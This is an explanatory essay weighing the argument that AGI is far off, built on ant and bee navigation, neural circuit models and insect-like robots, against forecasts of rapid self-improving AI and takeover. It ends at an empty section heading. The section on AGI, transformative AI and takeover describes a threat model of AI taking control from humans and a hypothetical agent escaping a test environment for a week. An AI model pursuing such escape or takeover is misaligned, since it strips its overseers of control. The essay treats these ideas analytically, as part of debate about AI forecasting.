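# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is far off, and forecasts of an early AI takeover

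## The two arguments and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. By late 2026, people who think about AI for a living disagreed by decades about how near it was. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or soon would, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Other researchers think today's systems still lack essential parts of intelligence.

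The far-off view is that AGI is decades away or needs scientific ideas nobody has yet. One argument for it is that no machine can live and work unaided in an ordinary patch of ground, as an ant does, so talk of machines that match people is premature. The near-term view is that AI will match or exceed top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks within a few years. Some who hold this view also expect such AI to take power from humans.

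### The argument from the ant

Written out in steps, the far-off argument goes like this:

1. An ant is a complete, self-sufficient agent. It acts on its own goals, finds food, gets home and copes when its surroundings change, all with a tiny brain and no operator.
2. No machine is such an agent.
3. What the ant has, and machines lack, is necessary for human-level intelligence.
4. So human-level intelligence is far off, and an AI takeover with it.

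An ant-level agent would be a single machine that could do everything an ant does without help. Step 2 amounts to the claim that no such machine exists.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3, which imply only that no machine has human-level intelligence today. To conclude that it is "far off", the argument also needs the premise that the missing thing will take a long time to find or build. Someone could accept the first three steps and still expect engineers to find or build it by 2029. The takeover half of step 4 also assumes that no AI below human level could take over.

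The word "necessary" in step 3 is also ambiguous. It may mean that a human-level mind must contain what the ant has, or that engineers will not learn to build a human-level mind until they have learned to build what the ant has. Evidence for the first reading would come mostly from the study of minds, and evidence for the second mostly from the history of engineering.

### Where the comparison comes from

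The four steps are reconstructed from several authors. None of the writers below states all four, and those who come closest write mostly about bees.

The clearest signed version of steps 1 and 2 is *Bee-level intelligence* (Lemire, 2017), a short blog post that the computer scientist Daniel Lemire wrote five years before ChatGPT. He lists what bees do (fly, avoid obstacles, find flowers, tell other bees where the flowers are) and says he knows of no software with this kind of intelligence. He puts the honey bee's brain at under a million neurons and about a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. He suspects that most computers already have far more computing power than that, which implies that machines lack something other than raw power. The next step he looked forward to was "not human-level intelligence but bee-level intelligence". This places bee-level intelligence before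 human-level intelligence, which is roughly step 3, but he gives no dates and says it is hard to tell how close human-level software is.

James Marshall makes much the same point on a Templeton World Charity Foundation podcast, saying that bees, with only a million neurons, were already well ahead of human efforts in AI and robotics. His colleague Andrew Barron concludes from this that a model of the bee brain could lead to better robots. Neither man presents his point as a forecast about AGI.

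The observation is older. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that Rodney Brooks, who later co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, watched insects in the 1980s and saw that they were far more capable than his robots despite having little brainpower. He concluded that engineers should imitate animal biology instead of trying to control every part of a robot's behaviour in code. Brooks is now sceptical of firms that promise human-like robots able to do everything a person can.

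*How Fruit Flies, Bees, and Squirrels Beat Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article on the opinion site Mind Matters, uses the comparison to reply directly to the near-term view. It disputes a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI was within reach. The article comes closest to making the whole argument, although squirrels are mammals with far bigger brains than any insect.

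Despite its title, Gardels's *One Day Robots May Be As Smart As Ants* is about the ant colony and says nothing about how far off AGI is. Gardels quotes the ecologist Rob Dunn, who writes that ants "are not inventively intelligent, at least not individually", and passes on a speculation by the scientist James Lovelock about what might follow once robots are as smart as ants or hornets. Dunn's remark is awkward for step 1 because the argument is about the single ant, and Dunn places much of the intelligence in the colony.

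Step 4 has its own defenders, who argue for it without insects. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that basic research must solve first: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have made no progress on any of the six. But the post also calls the time to solve them hard to predict, and that is a reason for uncertainty more than for a late date. Sarah Constantin's *Why I am Not An AI Doomer* gives more than ten years for AGI that pursues goals of its own accord. She doubts that current research will give AI adequate models of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that stay stable when the system's picture of the world changes. (AGI can of course be distant and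 still dangerous, as a reply to her essay on LessWrong points out.)

A second ant analogy in the same debate is easy to confuse with this one. Conitzer asks how ants could have aligned humans with ant interests if they had been in a position to try. In this analogy, ants stand for people and humans stand for advanced AI, and the comparison implies nothing about timing.

### The argument from rising abilities

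The opposing argument also has four steps:

1. The measured abilities of AI systems are rising fast.
2. AI will soon do most of the work of AI research.
3. AI that improves AI will quickly yield systems better than human experts at nearly everything.
4. Such systems could take control from humans.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out steps 2 and 3 as three numbered claims. He calls them the superintelligence perspective, which he does not himself accept. The first is that within a few years AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI systems, and that this feedback loop, called recursive self-improvement, will speed up progress. The second is that the process will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform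 the world very soon after it arrives.

Williams calls himself a responsible sceptic, but he thinks the evidence for step 1 is strong. Since 2024, the length of the software tasks that leading systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months. He also cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR found that models from the AI company Anthropic had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably causing most of the current acceleration. The second finding is relevant to step 2, because it would mean the loop has started, at least weakly.

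Step 4 comes from people such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, not from Williams's three claims. In *The Three AI Pills*, Mowshowitz separates three beliefs that people often treat as one: that AI can do what it already does, that it will do a lot more, and that within our natural lifetimes it will do approximately everything better than we do. He thinks many people in government and economics accept only the first. The third leads to step 4. If AI is better at approximately everything, he argues, those who rely on it more will outcompete those who rely on it less, AI will win an open contest, and neither weapons nor regulations will make up the difference.

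Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, regard all this as fringe ideology, but their account of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's fears gives the usual sequence. In it, people develop a superintelligence too quickly to control it, and the system works out that it does not need them. The second half concerns the system's goals. Steps 1 to 3 concern only skill, so step 4 needs a further argument about goals.

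Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the superintelligence perspective is wrong about speed and scale. The argument from the ant, if it works, would show more. If LLMs have made no progress on the problems that matter, then the rising scores in step 1 don't measure progress towards AGI at all.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, challenges both arguments. It defends the view that general intelligence is an ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that reducing it to a single quantity would be arbitrary. If so, an AI system's failure at something easy, such as finding its way home as an ant does, does not by itself show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. Excellent results on one type of task, such as a benchmark, do not justify conclusions about other types either.

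### How language models and AI agents work

Both sides are mostly arguing about LLMs. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text. For each position in a passage the network outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next, and the training program computes a penalty:

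penalty = −ln(probability the network gave to the piece that did come next)

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right piece a 50% chance, and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google explains to Musser that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

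Developers then usually train the model further on tasks with rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task such as a maths problem, and a checker marks them. The program then adjusts the weights so that whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that better text prediction at the start makes this later stage faster, because the model needs to make fewer mistakes.

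An AI agent is an LLM that a program runs in a loop with tools. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model writes the name of a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which writes its next action. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a limit. Normally the weights do not change while the loop runs, so any new information the system gains is kept in the text or in saved files. The venture firm Sequoia Capital describes this as AI moving from "talking" to "doing", a phrase that Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, finds useful even though he rejects Sequoia's claim that AGI is here. Whether such a loop is an agent in the same sense as an ant is a separate question.

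### AGI, transformative AI and takeover

Is a system AGI if it does every kind of desk work, including proving new theorems, as well as a good professional, but cannot tidy a kitchen?

The example goes only slightly beyond what has already happened. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Williams reports that others have since verified it independently. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) quotes Stephanie Zhan, a partner at Sequoia, who said in December 2025 that robotics firms were still held back by robots "only built for specific things". This evidence is limited because a human expert worked on the proof, and Zhan made her remark a year ago, when she was also optimistic that robots would soon become more flexible.

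Whether the system counts as AGI depends on whose definition is used. Hanna and Bender complain, with some justification, that the term has no precise meaning. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that it had a fairly stable meaning for many years, based on flexible competence in new situations, and that later writers weakened it.

| What counts as AGI | Does the system pass? |
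|---|---|
| Matching humans across nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes |
| Doing almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer (Brockman, in R&D World) | Yes |
| "The ability to figure things out" (Sequoia, in Liu) | Yes, and Sequoia says current systems pass too |
| Outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" (OpenAI's charter, in Hanna and Bender) | Only if desk work is most of the valuable work |
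| Generating $100 billion in profit (a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, in Hanna and Bender) | Depends on sales |
| Robust competence across a wide range of environments and tasks (the older sense, in Quattrociocchi and colleagues) | No, if a kitchen is one of the environments |
| Matching humans at physical as well as cognitive tasks | No |

So "AGI is a few years away" and "AGI is far off" can both be true of the same machine, if the first speaker means the definition in the top row and the second means the one in the bottom row. In April 2026 Brockman said OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, but he was talking about tasks done on a computer. A roboticist whose definition includes physical work, such as working in a kitchen, could say AGI is far off without contradicting him.

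Part of the dispute remains whichever definition is used, though. Many of those who bring up the ant think it has something that desk work also needs, perhaps the ability to learn from very little, so they would expect the theorem-prover to fall short at desk work too. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn better. His objection is about cognition, so adding a robot arm would not address it.

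Writers use "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever the system can or cannot do. Williams's third claim gives examples of changes that large, such as a century of technological progress in a decade or unprecedented economic growth. The theorem-prover could be transformative and still fail the bottom row of the table, for instance if it sped up science enough while people did the physical work.

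Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the future against human wishes. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment for a week before its owners stopped it would not have taken over, because its control did not last. It would also not be a takeover if a society knowingly and willingly handed its decisions to machines. A takeover need not kill anyone, though many who fear one expect it would.

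## What an ant can do and how its brain does it

The argument from the ant starts with the claim that an ant is a complete, self-sufficient agent with a tiny brain. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* are a good test case because they navigate bare salt pans that have almost no landmarks.

### How small the brain is

People often say an ant has 250,000 neurons, or nerve cells. AI Impacts, a group that mostly studies the future of AI, uses that figure in a review of what animals with small brains can do. Direct counts are lower. Godfrey and Gronenberg, in *Ant brains*, give roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells, depending on the species and the size of the ant. They blend a brain in a known amount of liquid, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, then stain the nuclei, count those in a few small samples and scale up. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for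 Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports Gronenberg's estimate of about 90,000 for one desert harvester ant common in Arizona. These counts include all brain cells, so the number of neurons may be lower still.

That is a small number even for an insect. A honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, and Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, counted about 199,000 in a fruit fly. Godfrey and Gronenberg put the fruit fly at only about 100,000, so these counts can differ by a factor of two. They think ants need fewer neurons mainly because workers don't fly. Flight requires very fast vision, and the visual centres take up almost half of a fly's brain but only about 2% of a typical worker ant's.

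The brain also runs on very little energy. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, weighed the brains of eleven species and measured how much oxygen they used. The largest brains, at 0.229 milligrams, used 1.64 millionths of a watt. The team measured the brains outside the ants, so the brain of a living, running ant could use a different amount. Still, the argument is right that an ant's brain is tiny, and by a wider margin than the usual figure of 250,000 neurons suggests.

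### Adding up the journey

A *Cataglyphis* worker wanders in search of insects that have died in the heat (Wahl, Pfeffer and Wittlinger, 2015, *Walking and running in the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis*). When it finds one, it runs home in a nearly straight line instead of retracing its path. These trips can be up to 1,200 metres long, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*.

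The ant does this by path integration, which means keeping track of the direct way home by adding up every distance and direction travelled. It gets direction mainly from the sky, using the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light around it. It gets distance mainly from its steps. If an ant walks several stretches, each with a length d and a direction θ (measured anticlockwise from east), then

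home vector = −[d₁(cos θ₁, sin θ₁) + d₂(cos θ₂, sin θ₂) + …]

The home vector is minus the sum of all the steps. Suppose an ant leaves the nest and walks 3 m east and then 4 m north. The sum is (3, 4), so the home vector is (−3, −4), or 3 m west and 4 m south. The nest is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m away, about 37° west of due south. After walking 7 m out, the ant can return along a straight 5 m path over ground it may never have crossed.

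A small compass error can make the ant miss its nest. If the compass is off by a constant 5° on the way home only, the 5 m walk ends 2 × 5 × sin(2.5°) = 0.44 m from the nest. The miss is proportional to the distance, so the same error over 100 m leaves the ant almost 9 m away.

But if the compass is off by the same 5° on the way out as well, the ant gets home. Its home vector is 5° off, but it steers by the same compass, so the two errors cancel and it walks in the right direction. Likewise, an ant that underestimates every step by a tenth will still stop in the right place, provided it does so in both directions. This let biologists investigate how ants measure distance by changing something between the trip out and the trip home and seeing whether the ant missed.

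### Stilts and stumps

An ant might measure how far it has walked by the energy it spends, the time it takes, the ground moving past its eyes, or its steps. Energy looked unlikely because ants judge distance just as well when they carry a load. Vision plays a small part. *Walking on inclines* puts the contribution of the ground passing below at less than 10% and says that desert ants ignore what passes at the sides. The idea that ants keep some kind of step count dates from 1904, but nobody tested it until Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf did in 2006.

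Researchers trained ants to walk 10 m from the nest to a feeder along a narrow metal channel. At the feeder, they caught the ants and glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts, and cut other ants' legs to stumps, halfway down the shin. Each ant then took a piece of food and ran for home in a second channel, parallel to the first, with no nest in it. When an ant has gone as far as it judges the nest to be, it makes a U-turn and starts pacing back and forth. The researchers took the middle of this search as the ant's estimate of where the nest was.

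The researchers then put the altered ants back in the nest and tested them again when they next walked to the feeder on their new legs. Each group had 25 ants, and the table gives the median distances.

| Legs | Altered at the feeder, before the run home | Altered before the outward trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal (for comparison) | 10.20 m | 10.20 m |

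This is what would happen if ants counted their steps. An ant that walks out on normal legs and back on stilts takes about the same number of steps each way, but the steps home are longer, so it overshoots. An ant that uses stilts in both directions takes longer steps both ways, so it doesn't overshoot. If the ants had instead stopped after a fixed time, those that walked home on stilts would have stopped short, because ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ones (0.29 metres per second against 0.31).

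The exact distances fit less well. High-speed film of other ants showed that stilts lengthened the stride by only 14%, from 13.0 to 14.8 mm, yet the ants on stilts went 50% too far. Strides get longer at higher speeds, so the researchers recalculated the distance assuming that ants on stilts ran at 0.48 metres per second. That gave 14.25 m, close to the real result, but those ants averaged a much lower speed. The same three researchers later compared strides at equal stepping rates and reported that the numbers agreed. The second test is better evidence than the size of the overshoot because it needs no such correction.

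"Step counter" is also a simplification. According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, the mechanism accounts for the length of strides as well as their number, since strides vary with speed and load. Presumably it cannot adjust for a sudden increase in leg length.

In the experiment, ants with bristles glued to their legs, or with half their shins missing, went on making successful foraging trips for many days. That would be remarkable for any walking machine, and it supports the argument from the ant. But on the first trip home the ants walked confidently to the wrong place, which weakens the argument. The ant copes well with the kinds of change its ancestors often met, but much less well with a new kind.

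### How a brain could do the sum

The adding up probably happens in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. The most detailed account comes from bees. In *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain* (2017), Stone, Webb and colleagues recorded from individual neurons and found that the region receives signals about both direction, from polarised light, and speed, from the scene moving past the eyes. They also used an electron microscope to identify cells that could do the adding, and built a computer model based on how these cells are wired.

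According to *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, one set of the model's neurons represents the direction the bee is facing as a pattern of activity over eight directions 45° apart. Another set keeps a running total of speed, adjusted for that direction.

A simplified version shows why this works. Give each of eight cells a preferred direction. Every time the insect moves, add to each cell the distance travelled multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the insect's heading and the cell's direction. For the ant that walked 3 m east and 4 m north, the cells end up like this:

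| Cell's direction | E | NE | N | NW | W | SW | S | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 m east | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |
| After 4 m north as well | 3.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 0.7 | −3.0 | −4.9 | −4.0 | −0.7 |

The bottom row is a wave with a height of 5, the distance to the nest. Its peak lies between north-east and north, and home is in the opposite direction. Neurons can't fire a negative number of times, so a minus sign here means activity below some resting level. The cosine comes from how strongly each cell responds to each heading, so no cell has to calculate it. For the return trip, the circuit compares the current heading with the desired one and produces a steering signal, as Stone and colleagues describe.

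In ants, this circuit would need input from steps instead of the visual motion that bees use. The model also only partly describes a real brain, because the researchers inferred what the adding cells do from their position and connections. In *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) show that a few additions, which they call hypothetical, would let the same circuit store the way to a food source and take shortcuts between sources.

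### How a brain could remember a route

Where there are visible landmarks, ants also learn what the way home looks like. *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory* (Ardin, Peng and colleagues, 2016) uses the tracks of 15 desert ants walking between their nest and a feeder 7.5 m away, through thick tussocks of grass. Each ant kept to its own route. The team rebuilt the site on a computer and tested whether a known brain circuit could learn those routes from an ant's blurry view.

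The circuit is the mushroom body, a structure that insects use for learning and memory. The model handles a view in four steps:

1. It reduces the view to 360 pixels, each of which drives one input neuron.
2. The inputs feed 20,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each one listens to ten inputs picked at random and fires only if several are active together, so a given view sets off only about 200 Kenyon cells, or 1%.
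3. All the Kenyon cells connect to a single output neuron. When a view comes with a reward signal, such as getting closer to home, the connections from the active cells drop almost to zero.
4. The next time the ant sees that view, the output neuron stays quiet. To follow the route, the simulated ant looks from side to side and walks in whichever direction produces the least output.

The model learns each view from a single exposure. It only distinguishes familiar views from unfamiliar ones, without using a map or computing its location. *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* points out that judging familiarity takes much less memory than recalling the views themselves.

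Ardin and colleagues also worked out how many views would fit. Each new view weakens 1% of the connections, so after m views a share of 0.99^m is still strong. The model mistakes a new view for an old one only if all of its 200 or so active cells have weak connections:

chance of a mistake = (1 − 0.99^m)^200

This reaches 1% at about 375 views, when nearly 98% of the connections are already weak. At one view every 10 cm, 375 views cover a route of 37.5 m.

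They then tested the model on 15 routes of about 8 m, counting an error whenever the simulated ant strayed more than 20 cm. It made an average of 2.6 errors per route, compared with 18.7 for choosing directions at random and 1.1 for a perfect photographic memory. However, the program put the ant back on the route after each error. According to *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, an animal that relied on the model alone would be lost as soon as it drifted slightly off the path. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* (Sun, Yue and Mangan, 2020) proposes that the mushroom bodies and the central complex work together, which would let one system make up for the failures of the other.

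Ardin and colleagues thought the model's 20,000 Kenyon cells were well below the true number, but newer cell counts suggest the figure may be about right. Kenyon cells make up about 24% of the pharaoh ant's brain, according to *A single-cell transcriptomic atlas tracking the neural basis of division of labour*. The same share of a 90,000-cell brain would be about 21,600, though this is only a rough check because the two figures come from different species. There is also some evidence from real insects that the mushroom bodies do this job. *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network models* (Jesusanmi, Azevedo Amin and colleagues, 2024) cites behavioural experiments and brain lesions as well as simulations.

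### What insects can learn

Navigation is what these brains evolved for. Can insects also learn something that nature never asked of them?

Honeybees can apply a learned rule to new things, up to a point. In one set of experiments that AI Impacts describes, a bee entered a maze, saw a pattern, and got a reward if it chose the matching one of two patterns in the next chamber. After about 60 training runs, the experimenters switched to things the bee had not trained on, for instance from colours to striped patterns, or from smells to colours. The bees still chose correctly 70–80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So they had apparently learned something like "pick the same one", not just which colour to fly to.

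These were bees, which have several times as many neurons as ants. When other researchers gave ants a similar test with smells, the ants learned to pick the different smell 65% of the time but never did better than chance at picking the same one. The researchers concluded that the ants had learned neither idea. Ants did better with sequences. After learning to alternate left and right through a maze, they continued the pattern correctly 72% of the time when the maze got longer, but only 43% of the time with a double pattern (left, left, right, right).

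A task that looks abstract may have a simple solution, so results like these are easy to overinterpret. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* reports that a model with a single neuron matched honeybees on a task that seemed to require a sense of number.

The ant's fast learning therefore looks specialised. It can probably memorise a view in one trial, but there is little sign that it can learn an arbitrary new rule. If the argument that AGI is far off depends on an insect that can learn all sorts of things quickly, the bee is a better example than the ant, though even the bee needed dozens of trials.

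### One ant and the colony

Many of the most impressive claims about social insects are true only of the colony, not of individual insects. Mind Matters, for example, praises the way honeybees choose a new home by a kind of vote, which emerges from thousands of simple interactions between bees.

According to Perl and colleagues, harvester ant workers forage for seeds, navigate, defend territory, build and maintain the nest, and look after the queen and the young. Workers in larger colonies tend to specialise, so one ant may do only some of these jobs.

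The claim that an ant is self-sufficient is right about a foraging trip, during which the ant needs no operator. But over its lifetime, a worker depends on a nest that other ants built and a queen that produces the next generation. Workers in such species are sterile, so their skills usually help the colony succeed rather than help them have offspring of their own. Even in the laboratory, Perl and colleagues kept their ants in groups from the same colony to spare them the stress of isolation.

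A fair standard for a machine should therefore ask for what one worker can do, including its part in a group, and leave out reproduction and collective decisions. An ant-level agent would be one machine with all six of these abilities, using them without human help:

1. **Finding the way home.** It can return from a long, winding trip without a map or a signal from outside, and follow a familiar route by sight.
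2. **Moving over unknown ground.** It can cross sand, slopes and clutter it has never met before, with a load if necessary.
3. **Learning from few trials.** It can memorise a route or the location of food after one or a few trips.
4. **Finding its own energy.** It can search for fuel in its surroundings, recognise it and collect it, with nobody to recharge it.
5. **Keeping itself intact.** It can avoid lethal heat and enemies, and carry on working when it is damaged, like the ants on stumps.
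6. **Working with others.** It can share food, information and labour with others of its kind, with no one directing them.

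## How closely machines match an ant

Step 2 of the argument from the ant is the claim that no machine is a complete, self-sufficient agent. One way to check it is to compare machines with an ant on each of the six abilities of an ant-level agent. Engineers have copied insects for decades, so there are good robots to compare with the ant on some of these abilities, but there is very little to compare on others.

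### Robots that find their way home

The robot most like a *Cataglyphis* ant is AntBot, a six-legged machine weighing 2.3 kg that Julien Dupeyroux, Julien Serres and Stéphane Viollet described in *Science Robotics* in 2019. It gets home by path integration, as the ant does. Its compass is a pair of ultraviolet light sensors behind rotating polarising filters. The light reaching each sensor peaks when its filter lines up with the polarisation of the sky, and the robot works out its heading from that angle. It estimates distance by combining a count of its strides with the movement of the ground beneath it, which it measures with 12 more light sensors, so it navigates with 14 pixels in total.

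In the outdoor tests, AntBot walked winding routes of up to about 14 m and then headed straight for its starting point. On average it missed by about 0.7% of the distance walked, which is 7 cm on a 10 m trip. The normal ants in the stilts experiment went about 20 cm too far on a 10 m run, so over short distances the robot looks at least as accurate as the ant. But real foraging trips can be almost a hundred times longer, and errors in path integration grow with distance. AntBot also does not remember what a route looks like, so it cannot correct itself by recognising a place.

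Tom van Dijk, Christophe De Wagter and Guido de Croon of Delft University of Technology dealt with this second problem in 2024 with a 56-gram drone. On the way out, the drone takes panoramic pictures, compresses them heavily and stores each one with an estimate of the distance and direction to the next. On the way back, it flies to where it estimates it took the last picture, then moves until its view matches that picture. This removes the error it has built up, and the drone then heads for the place where it took the picture before that.

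The drone takes its pictures as far apart as its errors allow. It relies on path integration between them, so it needs far fewer views than the model ant brain from the previous section. It followed routes of up to 100 m using less than 20 bytes of memory per metre, so a whole route takes up less space than a page of plain text.

The group that built AntBot has since put a version of the mushroom-body circuit on a small car-like robot, which follows routes by how familiar they look. The argument from the ant is therefore weakest on homing, which small machines can do with very little computing by using methods borrowed from insects. None of these machines went out to look for anything, though, and a drone this small flies for only a few minutes before somebody has to charge it.

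### Simulated flies

Another way to match an insect is to copy its brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring map of the whole brain of one adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons (between the two estimates in the previous section) and 50 million connections. The map records which neurons connect and how strongly, but it is not a working copy of the brain.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model in the same year. Every neuron in the model has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level, and it fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. When one neuron fires, the voltage of each neuron it connects to changes by

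change = ± (number of synapses between the two) × w

The sign depends on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits others, and w is the same number across the brain. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They tested many such predictions in living flies by switching neurons on with light, and most were correct. This is impressive because the researchers did not train the model to feed, and the behaviour came almost entirely from the wiring.

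However, the model leaves out much of what makes a fly an agent. Its connections never change strength, so it cannot learn. It lacks the chemicals that spread through a real brain and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. It also does not model hunger, so a starved fly and a full one would react to sugar in the same way. The most important gap for an argument about acting on one's own goals is that the model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, so the simulated fly never does anything on its own.

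Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues did the opposite in 2025. They simulated a fruit fly's body in detail, with around a hundred separate ways for its parts to move, and included the forces of air on its wings and the grip of its feet. The simulated fly walks and flies realistically. But an artificial neural network with none of the fly's own wiring controls it, and the team trained that network by rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies.

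The obvious next step is to connect the brain model to the body model. But FlyWire's map stops at the neck, and the neurons that drive the legs and wings are in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Anyone who joins the two models has to fill this gap, either by writing rules that translate brain activity into movement or by training another network to do it, which makes it hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's brain. Even a successful combination would be a simulation that faces no predators and never runs out of energy.

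### Rough ground, broken legs, fuel and company

Legged robots have become good at crossing unfamiliar ground. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues at ETH Zurich took a four-legged robot called ANYmal on an hour-long hike in the Alps, which it finished in the time recommended for human hikers. Its controller combines visual data with feedback from the legs, and learns to rely on the legs when the two conflict, as when tall grass looks like solid ground. The controller determines where the feet go but doesn't choose the route.

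A robot has also adapted to altered legs, as the ants on stumps did. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues damaged the legs of a six-legged robot and let it find a new way to walk. A computer had already tried thousands of gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and stored how well each one worked. After the damage, the real robot tried the most promising gait. If that went badly, it lowered its estimates for that gait and similar ones, then tried the next. It was usually walking again within two minutes. The ants did not need to search for a new gait, but the robot's recovery is still fairly close to theirs.

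Machines do much worse at finding their own energy. Robot vacuum cleaners drive back to a charger, but people install the charger and pay for the electricity. The most literal attempt to copy an animal was probably EcoBot-III, which the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built in 2010. It collected food and water from its enclosure, let microbes digest the food to produce electricity, and got rid of the waste. It operated for seven days, but very slowly and in an enclosure designed to feed it, which is an advantage ants don't have.

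A solar panel avoids the problem. NASA's Opportunity rover ran on sunlight for more than 14 years on Mars, longer than almost any worker ant lives, with nobody there to repair it. But engineers on Earth decided what it should do.

In 2014, a Harvard team led by Michael Rubenstein got 1,024 small robots to work together to form shapes without a leader. Each robot followed simple rules and communicated only with its neighbours. But the robots worked on a flat table, and people gave them a picture of the shape to form.

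### Robots trained on many tasks

Each of these machines does only one task. Many robotics companies now hope to overcome this limit by training a single model on many tasks, as AI companies trained LLMs on many kinds of text. A typical vision-language-action model, as this type is called, starts as a network trained on pictures and text. Developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink", and outputs movements for the robot's arms.

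Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one of the best known of these models. The San Francisco start-up says the model can follow new commands and combine skills to do tasks that were not in its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a two-armed industrial robot using the model folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding anything. The training data did include other robots folding laundry, so the model was transferring a known skill to a new body.

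These are the company's own figures, and those for homes can be misread. An earlier model, π0.5, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in houses it had never been in, but the 83% success rate that Physical Intelligence gives for it comes from an "in-distribution" test, meaning one that resembles the training data.

Comparisons by other researchers suggest that success drops sharply when the task or the surroundings are new. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested twelve models for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. All twelve did substantially worse on new tasks. The model that did best on them succeeded 25.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% on tasks from its training. In unfamiliar scenes, the best average success rate was 15.5%.

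*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary surroundings. Generalist robot models often fail or fall back on shortcuts when the height of a table, the position of a camera or the wording of an instruction differs from the training data. According to the paper, most published tests are also too narrow and use fewer than 15 trials at a time. So few trials give only a rough estimate of how often a robot succeeds. If it succeeds in 12 trials out of 15, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

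RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that one of Physical Intelligence's models ran a robot at a laundry business autonomously 92% of the time. If the remaining 8% was time under human control, that is 38 minutes in an eight-hour shift. A customer who uses the same model to pack orders says on Physical Intelligence's site that it has reduced fatigue for "our remote intervention team". So people still stand by to take over from the robots, and they do it often enough to get tired.

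In March 2026 Physical Intelligence also presented a memory system that lets its robots do complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. At the speed of the normal ants in the stilts experiment, a 1,200 m foraging trip takes over an hour. Cleaning a kitchen involves many more kinds of object than finding a dead insect, so the comparison is a little unfair to the robots, but ten minutes is still much shorter than a working day.

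*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) ranks robots from level 1, for doing one task reliably, to level 5, for meeting almost any everyday need. It placed the robots of May 2025 between levels 1 and 2, partly because most models stop learning when training ends, so a robot would learn nothing from a month in a kitchen. π0.7 would probably rank a bit higher now, but the drop in performance on new tasks in *LocoManiLab* suggests that the main obstacle remains.

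### Language models at the controls

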